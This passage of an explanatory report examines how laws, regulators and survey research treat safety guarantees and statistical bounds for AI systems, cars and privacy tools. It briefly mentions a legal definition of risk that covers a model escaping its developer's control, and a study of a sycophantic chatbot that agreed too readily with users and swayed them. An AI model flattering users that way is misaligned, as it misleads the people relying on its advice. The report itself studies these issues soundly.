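Giving an auditor access to unredacted material is better than publishing a bound alone, because the auditor could see the discarded runs and failed tests that a published summary leaves out. However, the developer may restrict note-taking and make the auditor work on its premises, which would make a large simulation hard to repeat. The auditor must report on the methods and information used in the audit, so readers of the published version should at least learn whether anyone reran a test or only read about it.

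Numerical bounds could still become legally binding through a developer's own framework. Suppose a company writes that it will release a model only if the 95% upper limit on its safeguards' failure rate is below 0.001. If it then releases a model with a limit of 0.002, it has violated its framework, and Illinois can fine it up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation. It would be much harder to show that a company had broken a promise to keep the risk "low". This gives cautious legal departments a reason to avoid numbers, which is a problem if regulators want explicit bounds.

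### False statements about catastrophic risk

California, New York and Illinois also restrict what developers of frontier models may tell the public. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of a 2025 law, SB 53, forbids them to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in January 2027, and the Illinois act use nearly the same words.

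These laws define catastrophic risk narrowly. New York's definition, for example, covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with certain weapons; serious crimes or cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight; or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. None of the three laws would cover an exaggerated claim about a braking system or a chatbot's medical advice.

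All three exempt a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. California added the exemption in an amendment that also reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Because the exemption requires both conditions, a developer who carelessly overstates a claim can break the law even if they sincerely believe it.

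Suppose a company tells customers that its model is "guaranteed" not to help anyone make a biological weapon. Its testers tried 3,000 times to get such help and failed every time, so the 95% upper limit on the success rate is again 0.001 per attempt. If the true rate were at that limit, another 3,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. An executive who had seen this calculation would struggle to call the statement reasonable. A court could also find the claim unreasonable if the executive made it sincerely but hadn't asked for the calculation. This is an inference from the wording.

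Members of the public can't sue under the New York or Illinois act. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties for misleading statements, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the same is true of California's civil penalties. The New York and Illinois penalties apply only to large developers, although the ban on misleading statements also covers smaller ones.

A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online summary, objects that the ban on misleading statements will discourage companies from discussing catastrophic risk, because silence would be safer than a statement that a court might later find misleading. This is a reasonable worry about interviews and blog posts, but large developers can't stay completely silent, because the same laws require them to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. They can still word those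 summaries vaguely.

### Evidence before the advertisement

For most AI products, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has broader powers over advertising. Its substantiation rule, set out in a 1984 policy statement, requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. A company that claims to have a particular kind of evidence, for example by writing "tests prove", must have at least that evidence. For other claims, the amount of support required depends partly on the harm a false claim could do and on what experts in the field would consider reasonable.

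The FTC considers how a reasonable customer would understand the whole advertisement, and it doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone. Fine print generally won't correct a misleading headline. Under separate FTC guidance, a company that advertises a guarantee should promptly and fully do what it promises. A confidence level doesn't include a promise to do anything, so a customer who sees one advertised as a guarantee might reasonably ask what the company will do if the system fails.

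In November 2024 the FTC alleged that Evolv, which sells AI-based security scanners to schools and other venues, had made false claims about how well its scanners detect weapons and ignore harmless items. One scanner missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used to stab another student at school. The settlement bars Evolv from making unsupported claims about its scanners' performance and let some schools cancel their contracts.

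A statistical bound could have supported a narrower claim. If a maker tests its scanner on 3,000 weapons and the scanner detects them all, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is 0.1% for weapons like those in the test. This result doesn't justify advertising that the scanner catches every weapon. If the test consisted mostly of guns, the maker also can't rely on the result for knives, and a school presumably needs to know about both.

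Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In April 2025, the FTC alleged that independent testing had found an accuracy of only 53% on general-purpose text. The agency also said that Workado had promoted the tool for many kinds of writing, although the underlying model worked effectively only on academic text. The FTC's order, which became final in August 2025, requires Workado to have competent and reliable evidence for any future claims about the tool's accuracy.

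The Workado case is the closest of these to a misused statistical bound, because the main problem was the operating domain. Even if Workado had tested its tool on a million academic papers and reported a very narrow confidence interval, that would not have supported a claim about blog posts. The FTC didn't rule on a confidence limit in either case. Both companies settled, so no court decided how much evidence their claims needed.

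### "Autopilot"

A product's name can also be a safety claim, even without a number. In July 2020 a regional court in Munich ruled that "Autopilot" and related phrases in Tesla's German advertising were misleading because they suggested that the cars could drive without human intervention. The ruling is weak authority by itself, since it came from a first-instance court and Tesla could appeal it, but California's case has gone further.

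The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) objected to Tesla's use of the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to its statement that the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". When Tesla published these claims, its cars could not drive themselves without a driver's supervision. An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025 and found that Tesla had broken state law. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that the name "Autopilot" belonged to "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

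The judge proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars. In December 2025 the DMV accepted the judge's findings but softened the penalty (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to change its use of "Autopilot" or have its sales suspended. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". By 17 February 2026 it had also stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing, which avoided the suspension (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

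Tesla then sued to overturn the decision. It says the agency unfairly and baselessly portrayed it as a fraud, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. It also argues that the DMV had known about the name "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" since 2016, Electrek reports. Buyers had seen "Autopilot" for about eleven years before the DMV's decision. The regulator's long delay may matter legally, but it doesn't make the names any more accurate.

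In October 2026 a US appeals court threw out an order that had allowed Californian customers to bring class actions over Tesla's self-driving claims, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). A ruling on whether customers can sue as a group doesn't decide whether the advertising misled them, but blocking class actions makes suing less attractive, because one buyer's loss may be small compared with the cost of suing a large company.

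### "Guaranteed safe" with 95% confidence

None of these authorities appears to have ruled on an AI product that a company called "guaranteed safe" because of a statistical bound. The table's entries are therefore inferences from the rules and earlier cases, not legal findings. They assume that the company tested honestly and calculated the bound correctly.

| Authority or rule | Claim | Likely treatment |
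|---|---|---|
| Aviation regulators | A neural network that controls an aircraft is safe because it completed 3,000 simulated flights | Far too little for a catastrophic failure, and no substitute for assurance of the software's development |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | A credit-scoring system meets its developer's threshold | Useful test evidence, but the developer must also manage risks that the test didn't measure |
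| Illinois audit | A frontier model satisfies a limit in its developer's framework | The auditor checks whether the developer kept its commitment, not whether the limit is strict enough |
| California, New York and Illinois bans on false statements | A frontier model is guaranteed not to help make weapons | Probably misleading, unless the claim was both sincere and reasonable |
| FTC | A braking system is guaranteed safe | Probably deceptive, because buyers would expect more than a simulated failure rate |
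| California DMV | A car with that system is guaranteed safe | Open to challenge if the phrase suggests an ability the car lacks |

The company's best defence before the FTC would be that "guaranteed" is a standard mathematical term, but few car buyers would read it that way. A footnote saying "95% confidence" would probably not help much, because it mentions neither the simulator nor the limit.

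"No violations in 3,000 simulated drives" would be easier to defend because the company could produce the records. But the FTC looks at the whole advertisement, so showing the car driving in rain could make the ad misleading if the company simulated only clear weather.

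## How do professionals and the public read "guaranteed" and a small probability?

The FTC judges an advertisement by what a reasonable customer would take it to mean, so it matters how people read a phrase like "guaranteed safe to one in a thousand". There appear to be no published experiments on how people read a statistical bound on an AI system's failures, but researchers have tested reactions to mathematical proofs of AI software, confidence intervals, privacy guarantees, climate forecasts and the names of driver-assistance systems. Their results bear on two predictions. Critics of the word "guaranteed" expect people to hear it as "cannot fail", while a developer might leave out the guarantee's conditions for fear that stating them would reduce trust.

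### A financial adviser with a proof

In the closest experiment, *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an online bank's adviser invest any part of it. One group read about an AI adviser called FinBot, with no information about its quality. A second read that the TÜV, a well-known German testing organisation, had certified FinBot's processes. A third read that a computer had checked a proof of FinBot's correctness, which provided "formal guarantees for its correct functioning". The fourth group's adviser was a certified human.

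| Adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Dependability (1 to 7) | Mean investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinBot, no information | 3.16 | 4.43 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, certified | 3.06 | 4.45 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, formally guaranteed | 3.04 | 4.41 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | 4.72 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

People trusted the third FinBot, the one with "formal guarantees", slightly less than the other two, though the differences are small enough to be due to chance. If they had understood the phrase as "cannot fail", they should have trusted it most. Tausch and colleagues see a hint of an effect in the guarantee group's higher median investment, but they found no significant difference in investment either. Given the spread of the answers, the guarantee could have changed the average investment by anything from about −€3,000 to +€12,000. The guarantee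 group also had the largest share of people who invested nothing, at 7.5%.

The guarantee did make people feel that they understood FinBot better. On average, they rated their own understanding 3.30 out of 5, compared with 2.95 in the group without information. This is a little worrying, because the introductory text explained only that someone had checked FinBot, not how it chooses investments.

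Tausch and colleagues then told half the participants that their adviser had gained 10% a year and the other half that it had lost 3% a year, partly because of the market. Dependability ratings averaged 4.91 after a gain and 3.42 after a loss, a far bigger difference than any guarantee had made. The public might react to a braking system in the same way. A few widely reported crashes could destroy trust in it even if they were consistent with its bound, and a few months without reported crashes could build trust that the data don't support.

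The experiment has limits. Participants couldn't lose real money, and few probably knew what a formal proof of software is. The description of the guarantee included a disclaimer that it didn't ensure proper standards and processes, and a company's advertisement might well omit that disclaimer. FinBot's guarantee contained no probability, so the result is weak evidence of how people would read "one in a thousand".

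Earlier studies of seals and certificates had mixed results. Tausch and colleagues cite some in which a seal did not increase trust and others in which it reassured online shoppers. They also cite Houston and Taylor's 1999 study of WebTrust, a seal that accountants gave to online shops with sound business and security practices. Shoppers who saw the seal expected better products, although the accountants had not checked product quality. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), an interview study of AI labels, found that trust seemed to come mainly from responsible authorities and from personal experience with a system. That would help explain why a proof from an unnamed source made so little difference to FinBot.

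### Researchers and the 95%

Regulators and corporate buyers may not read a bound more carefully than shoppers do. Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues, in *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (2014), tested 120 researchers and 442 students, all in psychology. They described an experiment that gave a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 0.4 for an average, and asked whether each of six statements followed from it. None did. The researchers accepted 3.45 of the six on average, and first-year students who had not yet taken a statistics course accepted 3.51, when random guessing would have averaged three.

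The most important mistake for safety claims is believing that the true value has a 95% probability of lying in the particular interval that was calculated. About 59% of the researchers accepted this, although a confidence level only describes how often the method succeeds over many repetitions. The harm this mistake does depends on how common dangerous systems are. In the earlier example of good and bad braking systems, someone might take "95%" as the probability that a system with 3,000 clean drives is good. That would be too pessimistic if one system in ten was bad, and much too optimistic if 99 in 100 were.

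All six statements on the questionnaire counted as false, so anyone who tends to agree with statements would score badly. One of them was that we can be "95% confident" that the true average is between 0.1 and 0.4, which many statisticians would accept in conversation. Miller and Ulrich argued that respondents may not have read the statements as the survey intended. The average score may therefore exaggerate the confusion, although Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) defended the original conclusion in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*. Even if the critics are right, people who can reasonably read a statement in several ways are likely to read a safety certificate in several ways too, so a developer can't assume that they will understand "95% confidence" without an explanation.

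The researchers in this survey were psychologists interpreting a two-sided confidence interval for a mean. Safety engineers might do better with an upper limit on a failure probability, but nobody seems to have checked. The problem isn't confined to one questionnaire. Hoekstra, Morey and Wagenmakers (2018) also cite an earlier study by Belia and colleagues, in which researchers badly misunderstood how confidence intervals relate to standard error bars.

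### "The strongest guarantee of privacy available"

Differential privacy is probably the best-studied case of a mathematical guarantee that ordinary people are asked to rely on. It limits how much a published statistic can reveal about any one person, usually by adding random noise. Suppose two datasets are identical except for one person's record. A method $\mathcal{A}$ is differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

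$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[\mathcal{A}(D') \in S]$$

where $D$ and $D'$ are the two datasets, in either order. The parameter $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) determines how strong the protection is. If an outsider thinks it equally likely that your record is in the data or not, a result with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ can raise their belief that it is to at most 62%. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the ceiling is 99.97%.

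Both methods count as differentially private, although the second provides almost no guarantee. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) lists privacy parameter values, per user per day, of 4 for a feature that suggests emojis and 8 for one that suggests lookups. It warns that companies could misuse the label "differentially private" to imply a guarantee when the parameter is too large to provide one. Advertising "99.9% confidence" without stating the limit on the failure rate has the same fault.

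*Advancing Differential Privacy*, a 2023 review, calls plain explanations of the privacy parameter critical because it ranges from "perfect privacy" at zero to "no privacy" at infinity.

Companies also differ in where they add the noise. In the local model, your phone adds noise before it sends anything, so a thief who steals the company's data doesn't get your real answers. In the central model, the company stores your real answers and adds noise only to what it publishes, so a thief could get them.

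For *I need a better description*, Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021) collected 76 descriptions of differential privacy from companies, the media and academic papers. Hardly any made clear which model of differential privacy they described. The researchers condensed them into six typical descriptions and randomly assigned 1,208 American online workers to read one or none. One description called differential privacy "the strongest guarantee of privacy available". People who read it had 1.9 times the odds of believing that hackers couldn't learn their information, compared with people who read no description. The figure was 2.6 for a description promising "almost no risk". Both descriptions were misleading under the central model, where hackers could still learn that information.

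Cummings and colleagues made 36 such comparisons without correcting for their number, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. About half did, far too many to dismiss as chance. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the word "guarantee", because the description that used it also called the method a "gold standard", and descriptions with neither phrase had similar effects.

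The guarantee also didn't convince participants that the system was infallible. The local model blocks all six of the leaks in the survey, but participants gave the right answer for fewer than half of them. For the rest, they either expected a leak that couldn't happen or weren't sure. None of the descriptions made them more willing to share their data. The guarantee did lead some of them to think it covered hacking, much as the WebTrust seal led shoppers to think it covered the products.

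### Certain and nearly certain

If people did take "guaranteed" to mean zero risk, the word would be especially valuable to a seller, because people tend to pay a lot extra for certainty. In their 1979 paper *Prospect Theory*, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered 95 people a choice between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000. Four in five chose the certain amount. When both probabilities were divided by four, to 25% and 20%, 65% preferred the larger prize. They called this the certainty effect.

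*Probabilistic Insurance* (Wakker, Thaler and Tversky, 1997) later applied the idea to a product that sometimes fails. People wanted more than 20% off the premium to accept a 1% chance that their insurer wouldn't pay. If customers value a car's safety in the same way, changing the claim from "cannot fail" to "fails at most once in a thousand drives" could cost the manufacturer far more than the difference in risk seems to justify. The manufacturer would then have a reason to leave the wording ambiguous.

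Another survey by Cummings and colleagues shows that real decisions about risk are less tidy. They asked 1,216 people to imagine sharing their salary or medical records, and to pick which possible leaks they would want to know about before sharing. For each leak a person picked, they randomly described the risk as zero, as equal to the chance that an intruder would get into the person's bank account through a data breach in the next year, or as higher than that chance. The table compares the first two descriptions with the third, and a value of 2 means twice the odds of agreeing to share.

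| Possible leak | Same risk as the bank account | No risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers | 1.91 | 2.97 |
| The organisation collecting the data | 1.63 | 1.61 |
| Police with a court order | 0.87 (not significant) | 2.07 |
| Other organisations | 1.25 (not significant) | 1.97 |
| A data analyst | 0.92 (not significant) | 1.23 (not significant) |
| Published graphs | 1.42 (not significant) | 1.48 (not significant) |

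Only the rows for the police and other organisations show a clear preference for zero risk over low risk. With hackers, people responded to each reduction in risk. Cummings and colleagues suggest that people accept some risk of an accident or a theft but want no risk of the organisation deliberately handing over their data. A brake failure is an accident, so drivers might respond sensibly to a low number. A company that promises not to misuse an AI system might have to say "never" to reassure people.

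### Small probabilities in words

Developers often avoid numbers and call a risk "low" or "very unlikely". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives such terms fixed meanings, with "very unlikely" meaning a probability below 10%. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), David Budescu and colleagues asked more than 10,000 people in 24 countries to put numbers on the probability terms in sentences from the panel's reports. People's answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they took unlikely events to be more likely. Their answers were closer to the official meanings when the numerical range appeared next to the words.

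This result suggests that the public can also underestimate the safety a claim describes. A developer who honestly writes that a failure is "very unlikely" may frighten people more than one who gives the number. Words are also too coarse to distinguish between rare failures. The IPCC's strongest term for a low probability, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%, so the braking system's one in a thousand and aviation's one in a billion would get the same description.

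Readers of an IPCC report may have strong opinions about climate change that affect their answers, while few have comparable opinions about safety claims for a new braking system. But the pattern was very similar across countries and languages, and there is no obvious reason it would disappear with a different subject.

### What drivers read into a name

A product name is too short to state conditions. In *What's in a name?*, Teoh (2020) analysed a telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers. Each heard two of five names for driver-assistance systems and said what they thought a driver could safely do while using them. The interviewers didn't mention the manufacturers or describe the systems, all of which required the driver's full attention.

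*New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), a summary from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports that 48% of respondents thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with "Autopilot". For "Traffic Jam Assist", "Super Cruise", "Driving Assistant Plus" and "ProPilot Assist", the figure was 33% or less. Six per cent thought a nap would be fine with Autopilot, twice the share for the other systems.

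With around 800 answers per name, a gap of 15 percentage points is much too large to be due to chance. Some people presumably recognised Autopilot as Tesla's and answered from what they had heard about the cars, so the word may not explain the whole gap. The survey also measured beliefs, not behaviour. Still, this is the strongest evidence that a label can change what people think a safety-critical system allows them to do, and it fits the rulings against Tesla's use of the name.

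Even so, most respondents did not think Autopilot meant they could let go of the wheel, and up to a third thought they could let go with systems that had much more modest names. Changing a misleading name would therefore solve only part of the problem. AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey Finds Names of Automated Driving Systems Causing Confusion* reports that 40% of 1,003 drivers surveyed by the motoring organisation AAA expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to drive the car by themselves. It is hard to know how much of this expectation came from the names, because the figure combines them all.

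Advertisements can undo the effect of a careful name. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* describes a later survey of people who used such systems. Super Cruise users were the most likely to think that their system made otherwise unsafe activities safe. Its television commercials showed drivers clapping along to a song. Its hands-free design probably also contributed to this belief.

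People don't always notice a system's limits, even when they are shown them. IIHS also had 80 volunteers watch videos filmed from behind the wheel of a Mercedes, with the dashboard display in view, and trained half of them on its symbols. Most people in both groups struggled to understand what was happening when the system failed to detect a car ahead that was still out of range. Training helped them notice when lane centring had switched off, but many still couldn't explain why. Drivers given a bound that holds only in clear weather similarly have to remember the condition and recognise when it no longer applies.

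### The cost of stating the conditions

There is little evidence that being honest about uncertainty destroys trust. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues ran five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website, for *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). Some participants saw only a figure on a subject such as immigration or global warming, while others were also told that the figure was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty but trusted the numbers and their source only slightly less, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words instead of a numerical range. These figures posed no personal danger to the readers, so a range around a crash rate might worry them more.

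Privacy studies suggest that giving a number can increase people's willingness to rely on a system. Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues (2023), in *What Are the Chances?*, asked 963 people whether they would share information under differential privacy. People were much more willing when the explanation included the strength of the protection than when they read a leading earlier explanation that left it out. They also became less willing as the protection got weaker. Developers with good results therefore benefit from disclosing them, while those with poor results have an incentive not to.

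Warnings about an AI system's faults also seem to reduce trust only slightly, but they don't protect people much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that was sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with them. Some saw no label, some saw a plain notice that it was an AI, and others saw a warning about the sycophancy, with or without its possible effects. The plain notice had no measurable effect. The sycophancy warnings reduced moral trust in the chatbot by less than a fifth of a standard deviation, which would move a typical person from the middle of the group to about the 43rd percentile. They had limited effect on the chatbot's influence on people.

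Because participants held a real conversation, this result may be a better guide to behaviour than the surveys about imaginary salaries and inheritances. If it also holds for statistical bounds, a caveat under a safety claim would not ruin sales, but it would not stop most people from relying on the system too much either. Companies would then have no good excuse for leaving caveats out, and regulators could expect only a limited benefit from requiring them.

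Airlines go further and keep the word "safety" out of their marketing because it makes people think of crashes, according to Gioino (2026) in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*. By the 1930s they reportedly also avoided pictures of mountains, night flights and maintenance work. Pan Am nevertheless advertised its security in the 1980s, until a bomb on one of its planes killed 270 people at Lockerbie in 1988. An aviation security expert quoted in the article says this convinced the industry to give up the word "safe" for good. This evidence is anecdotal, and the airlines worried that the word would alarm passengers, not that it would mislead them. But people still fly, so an industry can evidently sell a product that sounds dangerous without calling it safe.

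### Wordings that reduced misreading

Some of these experiments also tested better wordings. Budescu and colleagues' remedy was to put the number next to the word. Nanayakkara and colleagues gave people the odds, telling them that "x out of 100 potential reports" would lead their manager to believe they gave a particular answer, both with and without their participation. People understood the risk better from these odds than from a set of sample reports. A version with a grid of 100 small icons, some coloured in, also worked better than the samples.

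The denominator should stay the same, because people can mistake 1 in 10 for a smaller risk than 10 in 100. For the braking system, "up to 1 in 1,000 drives in clear weather and up to 95 in 1,000 in fog" is better than "1 in 1,000" and "1 in 11". A grid of 1,000 icons would fit on a page, but a grid showing one in a billion would not. No test described here shows how to make such a small probability meaningful to the public.

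A table modelled on food nutrition labels is the best candidate for stopping people from extending a guarantee to things it doesn't cover. *Models Matter* (Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2024) tested one in a survey of 698 people. The table listed who might see a patient's medical data, such as hackers, the police or the organisation's staff, and whether the privacy protection would stop each of them. On five true-or-false questions, people who saw the table scored 1.15 points higher than people who read the best earlier explanation. A text that only described how the method adds noise did no better than that earlier explanation, but adding a short description of this kind to the table increased trust.

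The table got its clarity partly by simplifying. It stated that people "will not be able to see your information", although differential privacy only limits the chance that they learn something. Smart and colleagues assumed strong protection so that they could concentrate on who sees what, and they suggest combining their table with an explanation of the parameter in future work. An equivalent for the braking system could contain both, using the limits from the earlier example:

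| Danger | Result of the test, if the simulator is right |
|---|---|
| Too close to the car in front, in clear weather | Up to about 1 in 1,000 drives |
| Too close to the car in front, in fog | Up to 95 in 1,000 drives |
| A collision from behind | Not tested |
| Any failure in later versions of the software | Not tested |

Pictures are riskier. Smart and colleagues gave up on diagrams after two of the four people who saw one version thought a "privacy barrier" kept hackers out, although the hackers were on the same side of it as the data. By contrast, *We Need a Standard* (2025) cites a study in which animations and diagrams of the data's path clearly improved understanding. Familiar symbols can mislead too. Google's Chrome browser moved away from its lock icon because some users thought it meant a website was safe, when it only indicated a secure connection.

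The only reliable way for a developer to check whether a wording works is to ask people questions that have right and wrong answers, rather than asking if it was clear. The odds in Nanayakkara and colleagues' study improved people's answers without making them feel that they understood the protection better, and the table in Smart and colleagues' study did the same. FinBot's guarantee made people feel better informed even though they had read very little about how it works.

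### The missing experiment

Researchers could test the first prediction by showing each person one of four claims, chosen at random, about the same braking system: "guaranteed safe", "guaranteed safe to one in a thousand", "no violations in 3,000 simulated drives", or the table above. They would then ask how many violations to expect in 10,000 drives, whether the result covers fog, and whether the driver may look away from the road. An answer of zero to the first question would mean that the person took the claim to mean the system cannot fail. The other two answers would show whether people apply the claim beyond what was tested.

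The sample needn't be enormous. Suppose 33% of people would let the driver look away after one claim and 43% after another. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.33 \times 0.67 + 0.43 \times 0.57)}{0.10^2} \approx 366$$

people, or roughly 1,500 for all four claims. That is about as many as took part in each of Cummings and colleagues' surveys.

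A second version should use professionals, such as vehicle inspectors, insurers and people who buy software for large companies. Each would receive the full test report, one of the claims, and a fixed safety budget to spend on a separate monitor or on something else. If those who read "guaranteed" chose the monitor less often, critics would have evidence that guarantees displace other safeguards. VIPER's history doesn't provide that evidence.
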